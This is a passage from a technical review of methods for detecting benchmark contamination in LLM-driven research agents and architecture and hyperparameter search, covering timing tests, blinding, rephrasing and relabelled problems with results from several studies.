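Researchers can also grade the difficulty of each problem and compare early with late problems of the same grade. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, did this for agents that try to rediscover published research findings. An agent gets a research question, designs and runs its own experiments, and writes a conclusion. One question, for example, is how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in a long prompt. (The published answer is that accuracy is highest when it sits at the start or the end.)

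The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the agent's claims that match the original paper with the share of the paper's findings that the agent recovered. The researchers graded 30 tasks as easy, medium or hard without looking at the agents' results. They used 1 June 2024 as the training cutoff for o4-mini and 30 September 2024 for GPT-5. The number of tasks is in brackets.

| Model in the agent | Difficulty | Published before cutoff | Published after cutoff |
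|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 ± 1.9 (2) | 42.1 ± 21.4 (5) |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 ± 9.0 (5) | 33.6 ± 16.8 (8) |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 ± 4.6 (2) | 24.8 ± 8.8 (8) |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 ± 17.3 (6) | 61.6 ± 0.0 (1) |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 ± 15.1 (7) | 23.1 ± 23.8 (6) |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 ± 14.8 (5) | 31.0 ± 4.4 (5) |

Comparing GPT-5's average scores without accounting for the grades would exaggerate the signs of contamination, because a third of the early tasks are easy, compared with one in twelve of the late tasks. Weighting the rows by their number of tasks gives an average of 44.4 before the cutoff and 29.6 after it, a drop of almost 15 points. If the late group had the same mix of grades as the early one, its average would be 38.1 and the drop about six points.

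The remaining drop comes from the medium tasks, where GPT-5 scored 21.4 points lower after its cutoff. If the ± figures are standard deviations between tasks, the standard error of that difference is about 11 points, so either chance or memorisation could explain it. On hard tasks, both models did better after their cutoffs. Wang and colleagues find no consistent advantage for older papers and say this suggests, but does not prove, that there is no strong contamination signal. Because the post-cutoff group has only one easy task and the error bars are 20 points, the test could have missed a fairly large effect.

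The researchers also argue that an agent that has seen a paper must still write working code, run it and draw a conclusion from the output. This makes recall less useful, but knowing which result to expect is still an advantage, and the score depends only on the written conclusion. The commercial agents could also have found the answer online, because the researchers could not block particular pages. They inspected the agents' logs and found no attempts to retrieve the original papers.

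The models' different cutoffs allow a sharper test. Nine of the tasks were published after o4-mini's training data ended but before GPT-5's did. If GPT-5 benefits from memory, its lead over o4-mini should be larger on those nine than on tasks that are too new for both models. Comparing the two models on the same tasks would control for difficulty, although nine tasks are still very few.

### Rephrasing can remove the drop

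All these comparisons look for a drop in performance after the cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used two sets of questions from the same papers to show that the wording of the questions can affect whether a drop appears.

Researchers collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted from May 2023 to June 2025. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from 1,098 of these papers into 1,643 questions, each with one definite answer and at least five steps of reasoning. They then tested eight frontier models, two each from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google and Meta, whose training data ended between October 2023 and January 2025.

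Accuracy was higher on problems published after the cutoff in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and subject, and the average rise over all 16 was 2.19 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78). In physics, every model scored higher on the later problems, by between 0.4 and 5.9 points. The only two drops were in mathematics, where Llama-3.3-70B scored 5.2 points lower and o3-mini 3.5 points lower.

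Zhang and colleagues then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing important terms from the papers' abstracts. On 400 papers from the same collection, accuracy was lower for those published after the cutoff, by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 1.5 for Llama-4-Scout and 2.3 for Gemini-2.0-Flash. These drops are small, and Llama-4-Scout's score rose slightly under one of the three scoring methods. On abstracts from an earlier mathematics benchmark, the accuracy of three other models fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

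The same thing happened with programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated competition problems. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear drop in accuracy on problems published after their training cutoffs. The researchers had o4-mini rewrite 400 of the problems, changing the names, setting and test values but keeping the solution method. The models no longer showed a clear drop on the rewritten versions.

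Difficulty alone doesn't easily explain this result. If the later problems had been harder only because they needed harder algorithms, they should have stayed harder after the rewriting. The models had apparently benefited from familiar wording in the early problems. But rewriting could also have made some problems clearer, so the experiment doesn't fully settle the cause.

Rewriting the questions doesn't always remove the whole drop. On multiple-choice questions about dated news events, GPT-4o-mini's drop shrank from 7.59 to 4.99 points when o4-mini rephrased the questions. GPT-3.5-turbo's shrank from 2.65 to 0.62, and GPT-4 went from a drop of 1.04 to a rise of 2.81. Some drop is expected here because a model needs to have learned about an event to answer questions on it, whatever the wording.

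To look for a mechanism, the researchers used OLMo2-7B-Instruct, an open model with public training data. They chose 40 papers known to be in that data and created one question of each type per paper. They then applied influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer, to a sample of 10,000 documents. For the fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper ranked first in 77.5% of cases and in the top three every time. For the LLM-written questions, it ranked first in 17.5% and in the top three in 25%. The model's answers to these questions drew on the source papers much less directly.

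### Why a missing drop does not prove a clean test

Zhang and colleagues say that contamination is possible even when scores do not drop on problems published after the training data ended. The early papers may well have been in the training data, but the questions did not lead the models to use what they had memorised. A flat result still offers reassurance that memory did not inflate the scores on those exact questions, but not that it would have no effect if the same material appeared in its original wording.

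A difference in difficulty can also hide a memory effect. Suppose memorisation adds three points to accuracy on the early questions, but the late questions are easier by five points. Accuracy would then rise by two points after the cutoff, with no sign of contamination. This could partly explain the rise in *Test of Time*, which had no memory-free method for comparison. *Test of Time* calls the rise a puzzle and suggests that the fast-growing number of new papers may include more trivial ones, which would make easier questions.

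The wording of the prompt could also decide the outcome for LLM-driven search. A prompt that names the benchmark is like a fill-in-the-blank question, and an anonymous task description is more like a rewritten one. Qwen failed to recognise most of the unnamed test functions, so a timing test that used only anonymous prompts might show no difference between problems from before and after the cutoff, even for a model that had memorised a good deal. Running the test with both kinds of prompt would show whether the wording matters.

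Confidence may be a more sensitive measure of contamination than accuracy. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on forecasting questions, which have unusually clear dates because nobody can publish the outcome before the event. Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro gave probabilities significantly further from 50% for events that happened before their training cutoffs, as would be expected if they had memorised some outcomes.

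The ranking of the models also changed when the researchers kept only the 94 clean questions, and had a correlation of 0.53 with the ranking on the full set of 208. Claude Opus dropped from second to ninth, and the much smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Some of this change could be chance, since a smaller set of questions gives a noisier ranking. The clean set also included 46 newly collected questions, which might have differed from the original ones in more than contamination, so the researchers repeated one of their main comparisons, between cloud-based and local models, on the 48 clean questions from the original set.

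### Timing tests on search tasks

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of problems from before and after the training cutoff for LLM-driven NAS or hyperparameter optimisation. The closest work is *ALE-Bench* (2025), which is a real search task, though the designs are algorithms. It uses 40 contests from AtCoder, a Japanese programming-contest site, in which contestants compete for the best score on optimisation problems such as scheduling and routing. The model writes a program, receives its score and keeps improving the program for four hours. This feedback raised every model's average performance by more than 400 points over a single attempt.

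The researchers plotted each model's performance against the date of the contest and saw no notable change at the knowledge cutoff for any model. The performance measure reflects how a program would have placed among the human contestants, who competed before anyone had published solutions. It therefore corrects for differences in difficulty between contests, as long as the standard of the contestants stays roughly constant.

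This comparison could easily miss a modest drop, because the researchers judged the plots by eye, with at most 40 data points for each model, and results vary widely from contest to contest. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini reached 2,000 points or more in six contests but stayed below 1,600 in 27. As a separate check, a contest organiser on the research team read all 12 programs that had reached 2,000 points during the four-hour searches. None resembled a human submission closely enough to suggest copying.

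Even the cutoff dates are uncertain. *ALE-Bench* uses DeepSeek-R1's release date because it found no official cutoff. *Test of Time* lists October 2023 for the same model, while the study of execution paths counts it among models with data from after April 2024. Some of the disagreement may be because different versions of the model share one name. If the October 2023 date is correct, DeepSeek-R1 is not a valid comparison for o3-mini in the study of execution paths.

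Tests on NAS and hyperparameter search are lacking because the existing benchmarks are too old. NAS-Bench-201 dates from 2020 and HPOBench from 2021, so for current models they can supply only the early group. Building a matching late group would require choosing new datasets, training every design in the same search space and withholding the scores until after the model's release. Random search and Bayesian optimisation could then be run on both groups to correct for differences in difficulty.

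Before running such a test, researchers would also need to score the best architectures from the old datasets on the new ones. If the cell that performs best on CIFAR-10 also performs best on a dataset collected last month, a model that proposes it from memory will do equally well on both, and no drop will appear.

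## Removing the name and description of the dataset

Blinding means withholding a task's name, domain and description from the model. Unlike the timing test, which needs problems newer than the model, it can be used on older ones. Researchers run the search with and without this information, keeping the data, scoring method and number of trials the same. If the model does much better with the information, it may be using a memorised answer, though the information could also have helped it legitimately.

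A careful version of the experiment has four steps:

1. Run the search several times with the full prompt.
2. Remove one piece of information and repeat the search the same number of times.
3. Compare the difference between the two averages with the variation between runs.
4. Ask the model what it thinks the task is, to check whether the blinding worked.

The most informative comparison removes only the dataset's name and keeps the description. A full description already gives a competent designer most of what they need, so the name adds little except access to whatever the model learned about that dataset in training. Giroux and colleagues ran a similar comparison by giving Qwen standard test functions with and without their names, but they also altered the formulas of the unnamed ones.

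Other removals test other things, and a fall in performance nearly always has an innocent explanation as well.

| Removed from the prompt | What the model may have been using |
|---|---|
| Name of the dataset or benchmark | Memorised designs or scores, or general facts about the data |
| Domain, such as chess or satellite images | Knowledge of the subject, or a clue to which dataset it is |
| Numbers of samples, features and classes | A sensible match between design and dataset size, or a clue to which dataset it is |
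| Feature names, such as "petal length" | Knowledge of what the features measure, or a clue to which dataset it is |
| Hyperparameter names, such as `max_depth` | General expertise about what each setting does |
| Example code | The example itself, which the model can copy or adapt |

### A blind competition for architecture search

The most complete example in NAS is AgentNAS, which Jeong and colleagues built around a planner and other LLM agents. The agents first design and test up to 160 networks. An LLM then turns the best one into a template with interchangeable parts, and a conventional evolutionary search tries up to 160 combinations of those parts.

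Seven of the test problems came from Unseen NAS, the collection that began as a competition on hidden datasets. The organisers chose data shapes and split sizes that resembled well-known benchmarks, so that nobody could guess the domain. In the Gutenberg task, for example, each "image" is a 27×18 grid of black or white cells that encodes three consecutive words from a book, and the network must identify which of six authors wrote them.

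Jeong and colleagues recreated these blind conditions for the LLM by replacing each task's description with a short specification under the placeholder name TASK_X. The specification gave the shapes of the input and output, the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) and whether a higher or lower score was better. The placeholder also replaced the task's name in the other agents' prompts. One agent, the data explorer, could still run code on the data and report what it found.

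Under these conditions, AgentNAS had an average error of 13.06% over the seven tasks, compared with 15.04% when the best of six conventional methods is chosen separately for each task. This is a demanding standard, because a user could not know in advance which method to pick. The best single conventional method, Bonsai-Net, averages 17.26%.

AgentNAS's entire lead over the 15.04% comes from Language, Gutenberg and GeoClassing, the three tasks on which it beat every published method. The benchmark classes these as problems for which designing a strong network from domain knowledge alone would be nearly impossible, even for an expert.

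These figures come from one run per task. Jeong and colleagues repeated three of the seven tasks, including Language, ten times each. The 0.49% error on Language was lucky, as the ten runs averaged 2.10%, about level with the best published method. Replacing the three single-run results with their ten-run averages raises the overall error to 13.84%, still below 15.04%.

The system therefore did not need the name of a task to do well on it. Jeong and colleagues blinded the model because the benchmark's rules require it, and they do not discuss contamination. But they also recorded the model's guess at the identity of each dataset and repeated four tasks without blinding, both of which a contamination test needs.

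### What the model thought it was looking at

The data explorer often formed a view of the task from the data alone.

| Task | What the data are | What the model guessed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chesseract | Chess positions, labelled by the game's result | Chess positions, labelled by the game's result | Correct |
| Language | Words from ten languages, encoded as grids | Sequences of 24 tokens | Almost correct |
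| AddNIST | Three handwritten digits, labelled by their sum | Coloured images from the MNIST family of digits | Partly correct |
| MultNIST | Three handwritten digits, labelled by their product | A coloured variant of MNIST | Partly correct |
| CIFARTile | Four photographs in a grid, labelled by how many classes appear | Ordinary photographs in four classes | Wrong |
| GeoClassing | Satellite images, labelled by country | A variant of CIFAR-10 or STL-10, two sets of everyday photographs | Wrong |
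| Gutenberg | Words from books, labelled by author | Body-pose, sensor or game data | Wrong |

The organisers' disguises misled the LLM too, and it mistook the satellite images for one of the familiar benchmarks they resemble in shape. The best evidence against recall in this study is that AgentNAS beat every published result in the comparison on both GeoClassing and Gutenberg, even though its own reports misidentified the data.

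Blinding can fail, as it did on Chesseract. Each position in this dataset is a stack of twelve 8×8 grids, and the model inferred that they represented six types of piece for each of two players. So in the blind run it designed networks specific to chess, and their code was so long that Chesseract had the highest LLM bill of all the tasks.

A model can guess the domain correctly without recognising the benchmark. Many chess datasets exist, and knowing that the data are chess positions does not supply a published design for Chesseract. A model may also recognise something without mentioning it in its written guess, just as it may leave it out of a reasoning trace. A stricter check would ask the model which benchmark the data came from and offer a list of candidates.

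### Putting the description back

Jeong and colleagues then ran four of the tasks with the real names and descriptions. The figures are test errors in per cent, so lower is better.

| Task | Blind | Not blind | Best published result in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddNIST | 2.42 | 0.88 | 2.09 |
| MultNIST | 3.53 | 1.03 | 1.90 |
| Gutenberg | 44.17 | 43.93 | 45.98 |
| Chesseract | 31.39 | 35.34 | 31.17 |

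On AddNIST and MultNIST, the information cut the error by roughly two-thirds. A simpler explanation than memorisation, though both are possible, is that the information revealed how the labels are computed. Each AddNIST image has one digit in its red channel, one in green and one in blue, and the label is the sum of the three digits, minus one. In MultNIST, the label is the last digit of their product. The blinded model had recognised the digits but not the rule that turns them into a label. Someone who knows the rule can design a network that reads the three channels separately and then combines the results.

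Jeong and colleagues credit the gains to this kind of knowledge. Both errors are also well below any published result in the comparison, so the model cannot have reached them just by copying one of those designs. But the experiment restored the name and the description together, so it can't show which of them helped. A third run with the description but no name would have separated the effect of the digit rule, which is legitimate information in the prompt, from the effect of anything the model remembered about AddNIST.

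On Chesseract, the model apparently did worse when it knew the task. From the logs, the researchers suggest this was because the data explorer in the blind run tried several simple models on the data before recommending a design, while in the other run the LLM went straight to designs based on what it knew about chess. If this is a general habit, blinding changes how a model works as well as what it knows, and the extra exploration could hide the effect of losing a memorised answer.

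However, the difference on Chesseract may be due to chance. Over ten blind runs, the error averaged 34.59%, with a standard deviation of 2.82 points. The single run without blinding had an error of 35.34%, close to that average, and the blind run in the table was unusually good. The model had also recognised the chess positions in the blind run, so it knew the domain in both conditions.

With that much variation, a study would need eight or nine runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of four points, and more than 30 to detect a gap of two. A Chesseract run cost about $78 in computing and LLM fees, so the larger study would cost nearly $5,000 for this one task.

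Jeong and colleagues did not blind Darcy Flow, which is the most interesting candidate for blinding. This task, from a different collection called NAS-Bench-360, is to design a network that predicts the solution of an equation describing fluid flow. All three Claude models they tried proposed a Fourier neural operator, a type of network that does much of its computation on the frequencies in the data. The dataset comes from the paper that introduced this architecture.

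The models may have been recalling the published solution to this problem, or they may have chosen what any specialist would choose for an equation of this type. A blind run, in which a model is given only unlabelled grids of numbers, would help to distinguish these explanations. If the model still chose a Fourier neural operator, the properties of the data would be enough to explain the choice.

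### Dataset details and hyperparameter names

In hyperparameter optimisation, two blinding experiments on LLAMBO seem to contradict each other. LLAMBO uses an LLM to propose starting points, predict the score of an untested setting from earlier scores, and propose new candidates. *Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Astorga and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with GPT-3.5 as the LLM. The prompts never included the dataset's name, but they gave the number of samples, the number and type of features, and the number of classes.

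In one experiment, Liu and colleagues removed these dataset details but kept the hyperparameter names, then ran the whole search on five tasks that involved tuning a random forest. The full prompt did best, but the search behaved similarly without the details and stayed competitive with conventional methods. The share of proposals that were within the allowed ranges and not duplicates fell only from 91.6% to 88.8%. The researchers took these results as a sign that LLAMBO does not merely rely on memorised or leaked data.

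The other experiment removed more, taking out both the whole problem description and the hyperparameter names. Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization*, replaced GPT-3.5 with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and measured how well it predicted scores. Its predictions became clearly worse and were overconfident. They worsened most when the model had only a few earlier scores to go on.

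The change of LLM does not explain the disagreement, because Liu and colleagues had also run this second experiment, using GPT-3.5. When they replaced each hyperparameter name with a label such as X<sub>1</sub>, both the predictions and the proposed candidates got worse.

| Study | Removed | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Dataset details | Whole search | Slightly worse |
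| Liu and colleagues | Problem description and hyperparameter names | Predictions and candidates | Clearly worse |
| Rychert and colleagues | Problem description and hyperparameter names | Predictions | Clearly worse |

Much of the difference probably arises because hyperparameter names guide the search more than dataset details do. Suppose the model learns that a random forest with a `max_depth` of 2 scored badly. It can infer that the trees were too shallow and try deeper ones. If it learns only that X<sub>1</sub> = 2 scored badly, it has no reason to go up instead of down. The dataset details matter less because similar random-forest settings work well on many datasets, as Rodrigues and colleagues found with a fixed default configuration. On this reading, the model relied on general expertise, and neither result requires a memorised answer.

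The researchers also measured different outcomes, the result of a whole search in one case and prediction error in the other. A whole search starts from five scored settings and collects more scores as it goes, so it can recover from poor early predictions. Prediction error allows no such recovery and would show the damage sooner. Running the whole search without the hyperparameter names, and measuring predictions with the names but without the dataset details, would separate the two explanations.

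In a third experiment, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for starting points while giving it increasing amounts of information about the dataset: no details, then the basic counts, then statistics on how the features were distributed and correlated. Even with no details, its starting points led to better searches than random ones did. The model couldn't tell which dataset it was, so this advantage can't have come from remembering the best setting for a particular dataset. The extra details improved the searches further, mostly in the first five trials.

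Those further gains are harder to interpret. Five of the datasets in LLAMBO's tests are standard teaching examples. Rychert and colleagues list Iris as having 150 samples and four measurements, Wine 178 and 13, and Breast Cancer 569 and 30. An LLM could certainly identify Iris from its counts, so the model may have adapted its settings to a small dataset, or it may have recognised the dataset. Giroux and colleagues' prompts gave only approximate counts, which makes recognition less likely.

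### When the search method hides the effect

*LLINBO* (Chang, Azvar and colleagues, 2025) also varied the context at three levels, which it calls fully, partially and minimally informed. The task was to tune a random forest that predicts the behaviour of a simulated robot arm. The final errors, from most to least information, were 0.055, 0.052 and 0.040 in one version of the system and 0.065, 0.059 and 0.062 in another. The margins of error overlap in both versions, so there is no sign that withholding information did any harm.

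This is weak evidence about the LLM, because LLINBO is built to limit the LLM's influence. It pairs the LLM with a conventional statistical model. In the first version, one of the two is picked at random to supply each new setting, and the statistical model becomes increasingly likely to be picked as the search goes on. In the second, the system rejects the LLM's proposal if it scores much lower under the statistical model than the statistical model's own best option.

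If the experiment on information levels used the same schedule as the main experiments, the first version would have stopped consulting the LLM by the fifth of its 20 trials, and the LLM would have supplied about two and a half settings on average, not counting the starting points. In a separate test, Chang and colleagues replaced the LLM's suggestions with random points, and the system remained competitive. A search that performs well with random suggestions will probably also perform well with suggestions from a blinded model, whether or not the model had been using memorised answers. Blinding is more informative when the LLM makes the decisions itself.

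### Example code can contain the answer

A prompt that leaves out every name can still reveal the solution. In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) at Leiden University had LLMs write optimisation algorithms for two standard collections of test problems, one with 23 binary problems and the other with 24 continuous ones. They note that earlier systems commonly included problem names in their prompts. They withheld the names of both the problems and the collections because a true black-box problem reveals nothing about its internal structure.

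They then measured which parts of the prompt most influenced the code the model wrote. They used AttnLRP, which starts from each token (a word or part of a word) in the output and works back through the network, dividing the credit for that token among the tokens of the prompt. They applied it to two open models working on OneMax, a simple problem in which the algorithm must find the string of bits with the most ones. The figures are average influence per token, multiplied by 1,000.

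| Part of the prompt | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Code of the current algorithm | 2.19 | 1.40 |
| Instruction to refine it or create a new one | 2.13 | 1.38 |
| Required form of the answer | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| Task description | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Description of the current algorithm in words | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Score of the current algorithm | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Example code has the most influence per token in both models, though its lead over the instruction is well within the margin of error. The code's total influence is far greater because it is many lines long, while the instruction is a single sentence. The task description, which blinding usually targets, has less than half the code's influence per token in Gemma and about 60% of it in Qwen.

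These are estimates for one easy problem and two fairly small models. They also describe the models' internal workings, so removing a part with a low score might still matter. Huang and colleagues have more direct evidence from changing the example. Searches that began from different example algorithms took different courses. In one search, they inserted a new example after the 40th algorithm. The 41st had little in common with the first 40, and the algorithms that followed closely resembled it.

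They used this finding to build a system that regularly puts strong published algorithms into the prompt. On the continuous problems, it beat the next-best LLM system by 14% on average. For each yes-or-no problem, the examples were the five best algorithms for that problem in the benchmark's repository. The model was not given the problem's name, but its prompt contained some of the best-known solutions.

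Huang and colleagues say openly that this was the system's purpose. But withholding the names would be worthless as a contamination test here, because the model does not need to remember a solution that is in its prompt. A study of recall should use a neutral example, such as the random-search program they gave to the competing systems.

Even that program contains expressions, such as `func.optimum.y` and `func.state.evaluations`, that a model trained on a lot of code might associate with the benchmark's software. The prompt for the continuous problems also gives the range of every variable as −5 to 5, which is the range this collection uses. Neither clue proves that a model recognised the benchmark, but a blinded prompt should avoid both.

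### What to hide, and what remains

Researchers therefore need to check everything the model can read, including text inserted automatically. In AgentNAS, the data explorer's prompt includes the name of the folder where the data are stored, and the planner's prompt has a field for a baseline score. A folder called `chesseract` or a published error of 31.17% would identify the dataset, so Jeong and colleagues also had to filter what the data explorer could see. Error messages and column headings could also identify it.

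Hiding more of the prompt also removes more information that the model could legitimately use. Without the description of AddNIST, a model does not have the rule that defines the labels, and a model that sees X<sub>1</sub> in place of `max_depth` cannot apply much of its expertise. A fall in performance is therefore not proof of memorisation. Removing one thing at a time, starting with the name, is better because removing everything at once would produce a large fall with many possible causes.

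An unchanged result is also inconclusive, because the search space alone may be enough to trigger recall. NAS-Bench-201 has six connections, five operations and its own notation, all of which stay in the prompt after the word "CIFAR-10" is deleted. HPOBench has an unusual list of tree depths. If a model recognises either search space and proposes a design it remembers, it will do equally well with and without the dataset's name. AgentNAS writes open-ended code, so it has no fixed list of designs to recognise.

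Researchers could also disguise the search space, for example by calling the five operations A to E. But the model would then no longer know which of them was a convolution, so it could use neither its expertise nor any memory of the benchmark. Blinding also leaves the correct answer unchanged, so a model that still recognises the problem can use what it remembers.

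## Changing a known problem or building a new one

A stricter test than blinding is to change a known problem so that the published solution is wrong, while keeping the problem just as easy to solve. A model that relies on memory will then propose the old solution, which a model relying on the prompt and the scores has no reason to do.

The simplest way to change a mathematical function is to shift it. If f(x) has its lowest value at x\*, then g(x) = f(x − s) has the same shape and lowest value, but reaches it at x\* + s. If a problem's parts are numbered arbitrarily, researchers can relabel them by secretly shuffling the numbers. Shuffling doesn't change the average result of a random search, so if an LLM does worse afterwards, it must have been using something about the old numbering.

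The kind of mistake a model makes is more informative than a low score. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) argues that when a model applies real physical laws to an invented world that has its own, the error is direct evidence of how the model reasons.

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) tests for memorised datasets in a similar way. The researchers removed every example of one class from a dataset, gave the model the remaining examples with their labels, and asked it to label the removed ones. A method that learns only from the prompt should score about zero because it has never seen the missing label, and all the conventional methods did. The LLM recovered the original labels almost perfectly for Iris and Breast Cancer, and recovered many of them for Bank and Wine. Part of this could be reasoning rather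 than memory. If the classes are numbered and the prompt shows only 0 and 1, then 2 is a natural guess for a flower that resembles neither. Testing with missing labels that can't be guessed would rule out this explanation.

### Moving the optimum of a test function

Giroux and colleagues gave Qwen unnamed functions whose optima they had shifted. The formulas in the prompts correlated at about 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 with the real functions. The researchers measured the distance from each of Qwen's guesses to the true optimum and to the textbook one, on a scale where 0 is an exact hit. Each cell below gives the distance to the true optimum first and to the textbook optimum second.

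| Function | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.23 / 0.27 | 0.31 / 0.37 |
| Styblinski–Tang | 0.03 / 0.11 | 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Levy | 0.03 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.30 | 0.41 / 0.45 |
| Ackley | 0.00 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.31 | 0.51 / 0.50 |

A model that recited the textbook answer would score 0.00 on the second figure. The lowest score in the table is 0.11, and that guess was only 0.03 from the true optimum, so none of the guesses shows the specific mistake expected from recall.

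Ackley is the most useful case because it is the only one of the four that Qwen recognised. Even so, Qwen's guess from the most accurate formula matched the shifted optimum exactly.

The results on the other functions are less informative. The Styblinski–Tang optimum moved by only about 0.08 to 0.14, because the distance between two points is at least the difference and at most the sum of their distances from a third point. After such a small shift, a guess can be fairly close to both the old and new optima. Distance from the optimum can also be misleading. Qwen's first Hartmann guess was 0.47 from the optimum but recovered 86% of the available gain, which is possible when a function has more than one good region.

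When the prompt named the functions, Qwen's guesses were 0.00 from both the true and the textbook optimum, which can happen only if the two are the same point. Giroux and colleagues apparently scored those guesses on the unshifted functions. A harder test, missing from the study, would name Ackley but supply a shifted formula, so that the model's memory of the function conflicted with the prompt.

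### Relabelling a game board

Relabelling suits problems whose structure is well known but whose numbering is arbitrary. One example from quantum circuit design is tic-tac-toe, where the circuit has to classify a board as a win for crosses, a win for circles or a draw. The circuit has one qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, for each of the nine cells. The design specifies the gates (operations) applied to the qubits, and training then adjusts the gates' angles. A three-qubit gate can act on any of 84 sets of three qubits, eight of which correspond to the rows, columns and diagonals that decide the game.

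The test makes sense only if gates on those eight lines improve the circuit. Baumann, Linnhoff-Popien and Stein (2026), in *Symmetry Alone Is Not an Ansatz*, measured this without any LLM. With 600 training boards, a circuit with gates only between one or two cells reached a test accuracy of about 0.65. Making cells in equivalent positions share their settings raised this to 0.68, and adding gates on the eight winning lines raised it to 0.76. Some of the gain could come from having three-qubit gates at all, because they left for future work a control with the same number of gates on triples that are not winning lines.

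*Discovery or Recall?* tests whether an LLM can find the eight lines by searching. It is an unsigned, undated web page with no signed paper behind it, so its results need more caution than the other results. It does print its prompts and gate counts, so some checking is possible. The search used Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve*, a system that keeps an archive of scored programs and has LLMs write new ones from them. Each new circuit counts as one generation.

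The experiment had three levels of information:

- **Lines given.** The starting program listed the eight winning lines, and the instructions named the game. A mixture of three small models ran for 100 generations.
- **Anonymous.** The prompt described nine inputs and three classes without naming the game, and a secret shuffle renumbered the qubits. Three models ran separately for 30 generations.
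- **Almost nothing.** The prompt gave the number of qubits, the allowed gates and a score after each attempt. The qubits were again shuffled, and the same three models ran for 80 generations.

| Information | Model | Three-qubit gates on a winning line | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines given | Mixture | 916 of 916 | 78.2% |
| Anonymous | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 of 89 | 65.5% |
| Anonymous | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 46 | 65.7% |
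| Anonymous | GPT-5.6-sol | 7 of 95 | 77.8% |
| Almost nothing | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 180 | 64.2% |
| Almost nothing | Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 52 | 65.0% |
| Almost nothing | GPT-5.6-sol | 12 of 18 | 62.3% |

When the prompt included the lines, every three-qubit gate fell on one of them. Without the lines, most of these matches disappeared. A reader who saw only the run with the lines and its 78.2% accuracy might conclude that the search had discovered the structure of the game.

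The best evidence of recall comes from GPT-5.6-sol at the anonymous level. In its ninth generation it wrote that its circuit was "aligned to the eight winning lines of a 3x3 board", although nobody had mentioned a board. Over five generations it placed eight gates on the lines of an ordinary board, numbered left to right and top to bottom. Only one of these gates fell on a true line of the shuffled board. The two boards share only one line, 2-4-6, so a model that used each ordinary line once would hit exactly one true line. These circuits scored worse than ones it had already found, and it stopped placing gates this way.

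Here the model recalled the game, which is common knowledge. Recalling a benchmark answer would be different. One such answer is the tic-tac-toe circuit that other researchers published in 2023, which Baumann and colleagues used as their baseline. Relabelling exposes both kinds of memory in the same way, so a misplaced line does not show which kind the model used.

The anonymous prompt also revealed more than its designers intended. It listed the twelve pairs of qubits that two-qubit gates could join, and these are the neighbouring cells of the board under their new numbers. Only qubit 0 appears in four pairs, so it must be the centre. Qubits 2, 3, 7 and 8 appear in three pairs each, so they must be the sides. The rows are therefore 1-8-4, 3-0-2 and 5-7-6. *Discovery or Recall?* treats the two diagonals as lines that a model could find only from the scores, and no run at this level or the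 next found either. But a model that had recognised the game could have worked them out from the list of pairs. GPT-5.6-sol had recognised the game and still used the ordinary numbering, although the list gave it enough information to work out the new one.

The comparison between levels is harder to interpret than the mistake, because the first level used different models and ran for longer, while the second removed the lines and the name and shuffled the numbers all at once. An anonymous run with the ordinary numbering would have separated these changes. If the hit rate were high in that run and fell after the shuffle, the likely reason would be memory of the layout.

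GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy of 77.8% is also hard to explain. It is almost as high as the result with the lines given, although only 7 of its 95 gates were on true lines. The same table lists it as finding none of the eight lines, which is inconsistent with having seven gates on them. A circuit can evidently do well on this task in some other way, so a high score does not show that a search found the lines, and a search that missed them has not necessarily failed.

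### Why 12 hits out of 18 may mean nothing

In the last row of the table, GPT-5.6-sol put two-thirds of its three-qubit gates on winning lines with almost no information, which looks like a discovery. Whether that is surprising depends on how often the gates would land there by chance and how many separate choices the 18 gates represent.

A model that picks triples at random hits a line 8 times in 84, or 9.5% of the time. But a model may pick qubits that the hardware connects more often than others, without using any information about the game. On this board, 22 triples contain two connected pairs, and six of them are the rows and columns. A model that picked at random from these 22 would hit a line 27.3% of the time.

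Evolution also copies earlier choices, so a simple count includes a gate again each time a new circuit inherits it from its parent. Of the 12 hits, seven were the triple 2-4-6, three were 0-7-8 and two were 5-6-7. Counting each triple once leaves seven distinct choices, three of them on lines. The table gives the probability that at least three of seven would be on lines by chance.

| What counts as a choice | If chance is 9.5% | If chance is 27.3% |
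|---|---|---|
| Every gate: 12 of 18 | 0.000000006 | 0.0006 |
| Every distinct triple: 3 of 7 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

The bottom-right figure comes from the binomial formula. With seven independent choices and a 3/11 chance of a hit each time, the probabilities of zero, one and two hits are 0.108, 0.282 and 0.318. These sum to 0.708, which leaves 0.292 for three or more. Because the triples are distinct, it is slightly more accurate to draw seven of the 22 without replacement, which gives 0.27.

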